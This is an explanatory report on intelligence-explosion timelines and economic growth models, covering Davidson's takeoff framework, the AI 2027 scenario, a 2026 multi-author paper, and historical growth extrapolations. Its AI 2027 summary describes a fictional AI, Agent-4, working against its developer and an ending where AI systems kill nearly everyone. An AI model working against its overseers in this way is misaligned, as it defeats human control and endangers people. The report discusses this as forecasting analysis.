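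Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, calculated how long the transition might take in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023). He measured it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

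Davidson measured the distance between the two points in *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that reaching 100% would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching 20%, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. He then estimated how fast developers would cover this distance through better algorithms, cheaper chips and more spending.

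| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate without help from AI | 8 |
| Fuller model without help from AI | 12 |
| Fuller model in which AI speeds up research and the economy | 5 |
| Median after varying all the uncertain inputs | 3 |

Help from AI therefore cut the fuller model's median estimate by more than half. The range was wide, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years.

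An early takeoff would tend to be faster because developers could still shift many more chips to training. In the simple estimate, effective compute at first grows about fivefold a year, partly because developers devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to their largest training run. Once that share cannot rise much further, growth falls to about two and a half times a year. If powerful AI turns out to be easy to build, developers will reach the 20% mark while most chips are still used for other work, and they can cover much of the remaining distance by using more of those chips for training.

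Davidson expected the step from full automation to superintelligence to take less than a year, because AI labour would multiply research on algorithms more than tenfold.

The model is now mainly of historical interest. Its median date for full automation was 2043, but in 2026 Davidson co-signed a paper that treats the full automation of AI research within a few years as a serious possibility. The model left out training data and the simulated environments in which AI systems practise, which have since become central to AI progress in mathematics and coding. It also ignored delays in putting AI to use, so AI could take three years to become capable of all cognitive work and much longer to actually do it.

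### Software, chip design and chip production

Most models combine processes that run at very different speeds into a single loop. In 2025, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, all at Forethought, separated them into three loops.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and training methods | Days for a small change, months for a large training run |
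| Chip design | Designs chips that do more work | A year or more from design to finished chips |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, with robots or human workers | Years for factories and power stations |

An intelligence explosion could run on the software feedback loop alone, on software and chip design together, or on software, chip design and chip production. The last case is called a full-stack intelligence explosion.

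Software is the obvious place for a fast transition to start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can put an improved system to work on its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait for manufacturing and construction. This cycle of software improvement can also run inside one company, but a fixed stock of chips limits how far it can go, however good the algorithms become.

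The chip-design loop is slower, because a finished design still has to pass through a factory. Making an advanced chip takes several months and hundreds of steps, and engineers usually find faults in the first samples. AI could shorten the design and testing, but it could not shorten the time in the factory much without changing the manufacturing process.

Chip production is slower still. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make the printing machines such factories depend on. The chips then need electricity, and a gas-fired power station usually takes two or three years to build, while a nuclear one often takes a decade. A new grid connection can also take years.

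Capital also limits how fast a transition could be. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 380. Even if computing power became ten times cheaper, spending would have to grow nearly fortyfold. American AI companies already invest a larger share of the country's output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Investment can't grow like this for long unless AI first makes the whole economy much larger.

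These delays do not rule out a software explosion, which would use existing chips, but they make it unlikely that factories, power grids and transport would change equally fast. The type of explosion also affects who would gain from it. A software explosion could give one company or country a large lead, while a full-stack explosion would need the cooperation of every country that supplies machines, materials or energy, and each could demand something in return.

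### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known description of a fast software explosion is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. At each stage, the authors estimate how much faster OpenBrain's algorithms improve than they would with human researchers alone:

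- **Early 2026:** Agent-1 helps with coding, and algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast.
- **January 2027:** Agent-2, which never stops training, triples the pace. China soon steals a copy.
- **March 2027:** Agent-3 codes better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but the pace rises only to four times the human one, because there is too little computing power for experiments and coding is only part of research.
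- **September 2027:** Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research itself. Its 300,000 copies make about a year's progress every week.

OpenBrain then discovers that Agent-4 may be working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps going because it fears China, superintelligence arrives within months, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain returns to models that are easier to monitor and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee. Large numbers of robots appear only after that, in special economic zones where ordinary regulations don't apply.

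The scenario thus keeps the order of the three loops, with software first and factories later. It also accounts for bottlenecks, since a huge workforce produces only a fourfold speed-up in March. But the rise from fourfold to about fiftyfold in the next six months depends on AI acquiring good research judgement very quickly, and there was little evidence on that in 2025. Detail also makes a story seem more likely, although each added detail is another thing that can turn out differently. A later section compares the scenario's dates with what happened.

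### The paper by 22 authors

On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and 20 co-authors published their paper through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and a policy programme at Cambridge University. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, all of them wrote in a personal capacity.

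The paper claims that automating AI research could compress years of AI progress into months or less, and that governments should prepare now by finding out how far companies have automated their research, developing ways to slow an explosion, and planning for its effects. The definition of an explosion requires only a dramatic acceleration, which can be finite.

One argument for a fast transition is that companies have already automated a good deal of their work. Anthropic, for example, reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. Such figures alone do not establish how fast a transition could be. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see this kind of automation as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it with the move from paper to spreadsheets.

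A more specific argument estimates how many AI systems could work as researchers at once. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, an AI system produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks over a working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that all of OpenAI's capacity would go to research, with none left for customers.

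Their estimate of speed uses the equation from the previous section, with λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as they estimate for recent training efficiency, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

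The value of λ is unusually high, since it is normally at most 1. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. The table lowers λ but keeps the same ratio of λ to β, which is what the historical data mainly determine.

| λ | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Months until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 |
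| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 87% | 32 |

The more conventional values nearly double the time to two and a half years, which would still be very fast. The ratio matters more, and in two of the three fields its plausible range extends below the threshold of 1.

Training time, the generation time that Ord considers decisive, is another problem for the estimate. In the paper's calculation, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, but large training runs can take three months or more. Developers would have to shorten the runs drastically or improve existing models without retraining them, and according to the paper, nobody knows how far either method can go.

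The paper acknowledges most of its other weaknesses. It describes the evidence on computing power for experiments as mixed, and finds no good data on which research tasks will resist automation. It accepts that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, as Cunningham and colleagues found, and that returns must eventually fall as AI approaches physical limits. News coverage lost some of this caution. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first wrote that self-improving AI "will" create an explosion according to the authors, and only later that they consider one far from certain.

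Chan and colleagues also distinguish the speed of AI progress from the speed of everything else. They concede that even a generally superhuman AI might not accelerate technology much, because experiments, supply chains and legal approval take time. AI could help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. But in computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. A software explosion might therefore transform digital work within a year or two but take a decade or more to change farms, hospitals and building sites.

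## What economic models say about growth under automation

AI could create a new kind of economy only if it raised the output of the things people buy and kept raising it faster than industry has. In most economists' models, this depends on how easily plentiful work can replace scarce work and on whether any essential task still requires people.

### Baumol's effect

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, such as personal services, grow. A hairdresser serves about as many customers a day as one did a century ago but earns far more, because otherwise he would take another job. Haircuts have therefore become expensive compared with cloth or wheat, and more generally, the tasks that remain hard to speed up come to account for most costs.

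A small example shows what this does to growth. Suppose output depends on two tasks. Machines do an amount *A* of one, people do an amount *B* of the other, and

output = 1/(0.5/*A* + 0.5/*B*)

If *A* and *B* are both 1, output is 1. The table shows what happens if *A* grows and *B* stays at 1.

| *A* | Output | Share of spending on the machines' task | Share of spending on the people's task |
|---|---|---|---|
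| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 91% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 99% |
| Infinite | 2 | 0% | 100% |

Suppose output is 1/(0.5/*A* + 0.5/*B*), where *A* is productivity in automated tasks, *B* is productivity in the remaining tasks, and both start at 1. Even infinitely productive machines would only double output, because 0.5/*B* does not change. Most of that gain comes early, since a tenfold increase in *A* already raises output to 1.82. Once *A* is infinite, output grows only as fast as *B*.

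Economists call the people's task a *weak link*. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and weak links limit output whenever this elasticity is below 1. If the elasticity were 1, output would be the square root of *A* × *B*, and an infinite *A* would make output infinite.

The history of computing fits a value below 1. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that machine computing speed has increased about a hundred-billionfold since the Second World War. Economic growth did not accelerate over that period. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so by the formula above, infinite free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

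### Steady growth from endless automation

Aghion and colleagues treated AI as the latest form of automation, a process that began more than 200 years ago. In their model, the economy consists of many essential tasks. People do each task until someone automates it, and then machines do it.

When machines replace workers, the workers move to the remaining tasks, which makes a large difference. The next table extends the example to any share of tasks, assuming machines can do an unlimited amount of any task they take over.

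| Tasks that machines do | Highest output if workers stay in their old tasks | Highest output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| All | no limit | no limit |

With half of the tasks automated, the same people can put twice as much labour into each remaining task, so the limit is 4 instead of 2. This assumes that a displaced lawyer can do any remaining job as well as anyone else, so the figures in the last column are optimistic. But moving workers to the remaining tasks explains how automation can keep an economy growing even when each of those tasks is a weak link.

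If engineers automate the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth settles at a steady rate. In one example, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year eventually gives growth of 2% a year. After 300 years, people do only 5% of the tasks, and growth is still 2%.

In a model by Joseph Zeira, both the growth rate and the share of income that goes to owners of capital rise as automation spreads. In the United States, however, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that they stayed stable because people invent new tasks about as fast as they automate old ones.

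The steady path, however, requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. If machines also get better at the tasks they already do, as when a combine harvester replaces a tractor, then growth, capital's share or both tend to rise.

Research works similarly in the model. Automating one batch of research tasks gives a one-time gain and, in the usual case, leaves long-run growth unchanged. But automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year raises the growth rate permanently, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. AI could therefore meet the test of a lasting change in the growth rate without causing explosive growth.

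### When machines do every task

Once no task requires people, there are no human weak links left. Output is then simply proportional to the amount of capital, and machines can produce more machines. In Aghion and colleagues' model, the growth rate becomes

technical progress + (share of output invested × output per unit of capital) − wear on capital

Suppose a country invests a fifth of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year and improves its technology by 2% a year. If its annual output is at first a third of the value of its capital, output grows at just under 4% a year. After 35 years, technology has doubled and growth is about 10%. After another 35 years, growth is about 24%. If the country invested half of its output instead, growth would start at about 14%. In either case, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date.

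Automating all research can have a stronger effect. The speed of progress then equals the amount of capital multiplied by *A*^φ, where *A* is the level of technology and φ (phi) is the same as 1 − β in the earlier models of AI research. Income reaches infinity in finite time if φ is above 0, but not if ideas get harder to find so quickly that φ is below 0.

Full automation is not even necessary if the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. In that case, income becomes infinite in finite time if

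*e*/(1 − *a*) × *b*/(1 − φ) > 1

Here *a* is the share of production tasks that machines do, *b* is the same share for research, and *e* is the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1%. If *e* is 1 and φ is 0.5, automating half of each kind of task gives 2, well above the threshold. If φ is instead −2, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the American economy as a whole, automating half gives only a third, and an explosion requires automating more than three-quarters of both kinds. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, an explosion requires automating all of them, so a modest change in this elasticity matters more than a large change in the AI's ability.

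A superintelligence that could only think would not remove the weak links either. Aghion and colleagues divided tasks into cognitive and physical ones, and found that even infinite intelligence might have only modest direct effects if production needs both. It could still cause explosive growth indirectly, by inventing better ways to do physical work. But some processes have limits that no invention can remove, such as the thermodynamic limit on a power station's efficiency.

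They also described an economic obstacle missing from the engineering arguments. Firms pay for research because they expect to profit from an invention until someone replaces it. If AI produced the replacement almost immediately, that profit would vanish, and nobody would have a reason to fund research that still needed some paid human work.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus proposed a way to check whether the economy was approaching a singularity, which he defined as a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth rise sharply. His key question was how well information can replace other inputs.

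In a typical simulation described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital can replace labour easily enough that the fixed number of workers doesn't limit growth. Growth accelerates and capital's share of income rises, even with a constant rate of innovation and no self-improving machines.

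A model like this predicts changes that should appear in economic statistics before growth takes off. Nordhaus looked for six of them, mainly in official US data for the decades after the Second World War.

| Expected sign | What the figures showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Failed |
| Capital's share of income heads for 100% | It was rising slowly | Passed |
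| Capital goods get cheaper at a rising rate | Outside computing, prices fell slowly | Failed |
| Capital grows faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Failed |
| Computers and software take over the capital stock | Their share was rising slowly | Passed |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Failed |

Even the two passes were weak. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, concludes from the tests that the singularity will not come before 2100. A rise in capital's share is also ambiguous, because bouts of automation produce a high capital share with slow growth in one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations.

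The tests are good evidence that computers had not started an economic singularity by the 2010s. They are weaker evidence about AI that could do all research, because they are designed to detect a gradual approach. If growth explodes only when the last weak link disappears, the statistics may look normal until shortly before. Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, before the current wave of AI investment, and it is unclear whether anyone has rerun all six tests on newer figures. Rerunning them would take little work, and data-centre spending would probably show up first in the tests on capital goods and the capital stock.

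### The case for explosive growth

Explosive growth usually means growth of about 30% a year, ten times the recent world rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that AI able to replace human labour broadly could cause it. Doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output even without new ideas. The extra workers also find new ideas, which everyone can use at once, so output more than doubles. In rich countries this no longer causes runaway growth, because wealthier people don't have more children. But a country could turn its extra output into AI workers by building more computers.

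They then assessed nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They still concluded only that explosive growth was plausible, and that high confidence in it was not justified.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a literature review by Trammell and Korinek, found that automating all production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, because machines could then replicate themselves. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone, because a shortage of workers to produce the new designs could still limit growth.

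In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Two feedback loops drive this result: progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output funds more research. Together, the loops can sustain an acceleration even when each is too weak to do so alone.

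Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop within AI research has about 60% of the strength required to sustain itself (9% per point of AI capability, against a threshold of 15%). Under their formula for adding the loops, economic feedback loops would have to supply the other 40%. If this came only from bigger training runs, each extra point of AI capability would have to raise spending on computing power by about 6%.

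World output is not responding to AI that strongly. It would have had to more than double over the 16 points between the two Claude models in that estimate. But AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the loop can also operate through a single company's budget. The economic loop may therefore already be strong within the AI industry, as long as investors keep supplying most of the money. Local opposition can also interrupt the loop, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

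Davidson and colleagues' simulation assumes that AI already does all software research, which is the most disputed step. Its six years are therefore not a forecast from today. Bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough, so the argument again depends on how quickly AI can take over the tasks that limit growth.

### The case for modest effects

Acemoglu published the best-known low estimate in 2024. He multiplied the share of tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14%. This gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 points a year.

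The method is sound for small changes, but the result depends on the accuracy of its two inputs. Acemoglu based the cost savings on experiments with early chatbots and left out any effect of AI on research. His estimate now mostly describes what AI might have done if it had stopped improving in 2023.

The argument from weak links is stronger because it accepts that AI will keep improving. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide, for example, which hypothesis to test. He considers faster growth "distinctly possible" but expects the large gains to come late, after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from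 the same essay in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*.

Weak links could also mean that AI's dangers arrive before its large economic benefits, because breaking one link can ruin a whole chain even though improving one does little. AI that is superhuman only at software, for example, could do great damage to the financial system well before it made people much richer.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) tries to measure how much automation has contributed to economic growth. According to Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation accounts for around half of past growth. Replacing a worker with a machine brings no gain in itself, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the worker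 would have. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their machines, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that followed.

In one projection from the model, AI continues the pattern of the whole private economy since 1950, and growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

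The numbers are preliminary. In an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti, output was only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. They also had to ask ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in which year, a step they call "heroic".

Coey (2026) replied to the earlier figures in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, tracing most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes production bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of the framework but expects automation to happen earlier than even the fastest scenario allows. Growth in that scenario reaches 13% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then.

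Even 13% growth a year would be extraordinary, since it would double the economy in less than six years. In one version of the most prominent model of why AI's effects should be slow, the economy would therefore pass the growth test within fifteen years, so the two camps are closer on theory than their headline claims suggest.

Evidence from the past favors weak-link models, in which the tasks hardest to automate limit growth, over models of explosive growth. But past machines always left some tasks to people, so this evidence can't show when, or whether, AI and robots will take over the last ones. Models of explosive growth assume that this will happen soon, which proponents still have to show for physical work and care as well as for software.

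### Wages and the owners of capital

Weak links would benefit the people who do them. In the first table, their share of spending rises from 50% to 100% as machines improve. In the steady-growth model, capital's share of income settles at about a third, and workers as a group keep the other two-thirds even though they do a shrinking share of the tasks. Their wages then grow as fast as the economy.

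These shares depend on two opposing forces. Automating more tasks moves income towards the owners of machines, but having more machines makes what they produce cheaper, which moves income back towards workers. Aghion and colleagues found that either force can be stronger, and that nobody knows enough about how automation proceeds to say which will be.

Once machines can do every task, the price of using a machine sets a ceiling on wages, because firms hire a person only while that costs less. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation reliably lowers labour's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall, because they are a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total. If output grows a hundredfold and labour's share falls from 60% to 6%, total wages rise tenfold, but if the share falls to 0.3%, they halve.

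Whether automation raises or lowers real wages depends partly on natural resources. If land and energy are scarce, machines and people compete for them, and a worker's pay may buy less food and housing even as manufactured goods become almost free. The effect on wages also depends on whether new technology makes human work more useful or only improves the machines. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages grow ever faster while labour's share of income shrinks, which is why he counted rising wage growth as a sign of the singularity.

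If the labour share fell, who would be poor would also depend on who owned the machines. Most households could live well without wages if they owned shares in the machines, directly or through pension funds and the state. If a few companies owned nearly all the machines, the rest of the population would depend on taxes and transfers and could no longer bargain by withholding its work.

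## What long-run growth records show

Economic models allow growth to explode under some conditions, and historical records can show whether it has ever done so. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot argued in *Science* that world population had been growing in this way for two thousand years. When they extended their curve, it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

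### The population curve of 1960

Crowding usually slows the growth of animal populations. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate and can work together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

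In the formula, 2026.87 is the date in November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. Because the exponent is so close to 1, population roughly doubles each time the time left until that date halves. The table compares the formula with figures from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) for 1960 and 1980, and with United Nations estimates for the later years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula | Actual yearly growth |
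|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% | 1.0% |

For over thirty years, the formula underestimated world population. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the curve at the halfway point in 1994, but IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that it began to fall behind around 1993. With the constants as printed, population drops below the curve in 1994 or 1995.

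The slowdown was visible earlier in the growth rate, which peaked in the 1960s. By the 1980s it was below the formula's rate, although the population was still above the formula's curve.

The formula failed because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had wanted families of just over two children, but they expected governments to have to bring this about with laws and taxes. (Kremer presumes that they meant the infinite population as a joke.)

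The doomsday date remained quite uncertain even though the curve fit two thousand years of data well. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that the curve still fits reasonably well if doomsday is moved to about 2100 and the exponent is raised to 1.17. The formula also fails for the distant past, since it dates the first human to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

Some recent coverage understates how unusual the forecast was. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) calls von Foerster's model exponential, but exponential growth at the 1960 rate of 2% a year would have produced only about 11 billion people by 2026.

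### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

Michael Kremer's economic explanation for this pattern rests on two assumptions. The first is that more people produce more ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same however many people use it, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The second is that better technology supports more people. When a new crop raises incomes, for example, families grow until income per person returns to its earlier level. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries before industrialisation and found that better technology led to larger populations but not to lasting gains in income per person.

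Together, the assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size. In Kremer's data, which go back a million years, each additional billion people adds about half a percentage point to the yearly growth rate. For 1900, when there were 1.6 billion people, this gives 0.85%, close to the actual 0.83%. For 2020 it gives about 4%, four times the actual rate.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people mean more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the four regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026.

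This is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate. The simplest version of the model also predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated density.

The loop eventually sped up technological progress so much that population could not grow quickly enough to use up the gains, and incomes rose. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, so the loop broke and extra output went into higher living standards instead of more potential inventors. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this change to explain why world output accelerated over ten thousand years while output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150 years.

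AI could restore the loop if it did the work of inventors. Erdil and Besiroglu argued that extra output could then buy more AI workers, whatever the birth rate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Robin Hanson pointed out that a factory can produce machine workers much faster than parents and schools can produce human ones. He thought this alone could easily double or quadruple growth.

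Each improvement in technology may add less labour in an AI loop than it did in the old loop between technology and population. If land earns a third of farm output, Kremer's equations imply that 1% better technology supports 3% more people. AI that is 1% more efficient supplies only 1% more labour on the same chips. The old loop could therefore keep accelerating even if ideas got harder to find at a rate that would stall an AI loop.

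In the notation used earlier for AI research, Kremer's rough estimates are 1.2 for λ, the return to more researchers, and 0.6 for β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. These values would allow both loops to accelerate. But Bloom and colleagues' figures for the modern American economy imply a β of about 3. Past acceleration is therefore good evidence that such a loop can exist, but a poor guide to how strong the next one would be.

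### Hanson's growth modes

Kremer described one continuous acceleration. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) instead describes long periods of steady exponential growth with rare jumps between them. Hanson fitted this pattern to estimates of world output over two million years. The table shows his preferred version.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the last mode |
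|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |
| Next mode, extrapolated | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | not dated precisely | about 140 to 250 times |

The extrapolation assumes that the next jump will be about as large as the earlier ones. The timing of that jump is even less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson obtained a future date, 2072, by also using the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as a comparison.

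Hanson's preferred version also predicts that industrial growth will settle at a doubling time of 6.3 years, or nearly 12% a year. World growth shows no sign of approaching that rate. His other version, with four modes, fits the past almost as well and gives industrial growth a doubling time of 15 years, which is much closer to what happened. But in that version, the next mode's doubling time could be anywhere from 18 days to four years. With so few transitions to compare, a small change in the model can change the forecast enormously.

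In one test, the four-mode version used only data up to 1900 and predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century. It actually grew 37-fold. However, this was a forecast of continued growth within a mode, not of a jump to another.

Hanson gave simpler figures in the IEEE Spectrum article, with output doubling every 900 years under farming and every 15 under industry, and past jumps in the growth rate of between 60- and 250-fold. He concluded that the next doubling time would be between a week and a month, but his figures imply three weeks to three months. In a later version of the original paper, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century.

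### Roodman's date of 2047

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) returned to a continuous curve but fitted it to world output instead of population. His series runs from 10,000 BC, when 4 million people each had a subsistence income of $400 a year ($1.6 billion in total), to 2019, when output was about $74 trillion. He added random shocks to the model so that plagues and wars could push growth off its path, and simulated thousands of histories.

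When the simulations start from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The range accounts for random events and the imprecision of the fit, but it assumes that the equation has the right form. Under that assumption, the chance that output never becomes infinite is one in 10^69, and the assumption is the main reason this figure is so small.

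Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each stretch of history from the data before it. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while all four data points since 1990 were low for the model. Growth in the nineteenth century was therefore faster than earlier history would suggest, and recent growth has been slower. His simplest curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth of 11% a year from 2019. At 3% a year, output would reach about $125 trillion by then.

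Roodman reads the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as the time people take to adopt inventions, or limits on natural resources. In a version where growth uses up natural resources, the explosion turns into a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion. His judgement about AI comes from theories of growth, since the series contains no information about AI.

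All these curves also depend on much the same data. Estimates of world output before 1800 are mostly population estimates multiplied by an income close to subsistence, so they are hardly independent of the population record. The population figures come largely from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), even Angus Maddison, the best-known historian of world output, drew heavily on their work for the period before 1500.

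Kremer tried three other sets of population estimates and found that growth rose with population in each, so the acceleration seems fairly secure. The data are much too rough to show when it ended or whether it happened smoothly or in steps.

### Kurzweil's law and the choice of milestones

Under Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, technology as a whole progresses faster and faster, as biological evolution did before it, because each stage produces better tools for building the next. Improvement in any single technology slows as that technology approaches its limits, but another then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil thinks the law makes a singularity inevitable.

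His computing data are measurements, but the evidence for a law covering all of history is mostly lists of milestones, such as the first cells, speech, farming and the computer. On his charts, the gaps between milestones shrink steadily towards the present.

People remember recent events in more detail, so the gaps in a list of major events would shrink towards the present even without any acceleration. Someone who made such a list in 1500 would probably have included the printing press and the cannon, and would have found the gaps shrinking towards 1500. Plotting the list on logarithmic axes, with time running backwards from today, adds to the effect because the period from 10 to 100 years ago takes up as much room as the period from 100 to 1,000 years ago. Hanson avoided this problem in one of his graphs by plotting growth rates against the size of the economy, which requires no reference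 date.

The physicist Theodore Modis compiled one of the best-known lists of milestones from thirteen sources, including himself. Many of its dates are averages of clustered events. Kurzweil published a chart of these milestones, but Modis drew the opposite conclusion from them. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he fitted an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and estimated that change had been fastest around 1990.

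The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential. At 1% of its ceiling, an S-curve is 1% below the matching exponential, and at 10% it is 10% below. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high. This supports Modis's warning about extrapolation, but it also means early data can't show where the ceiling is.

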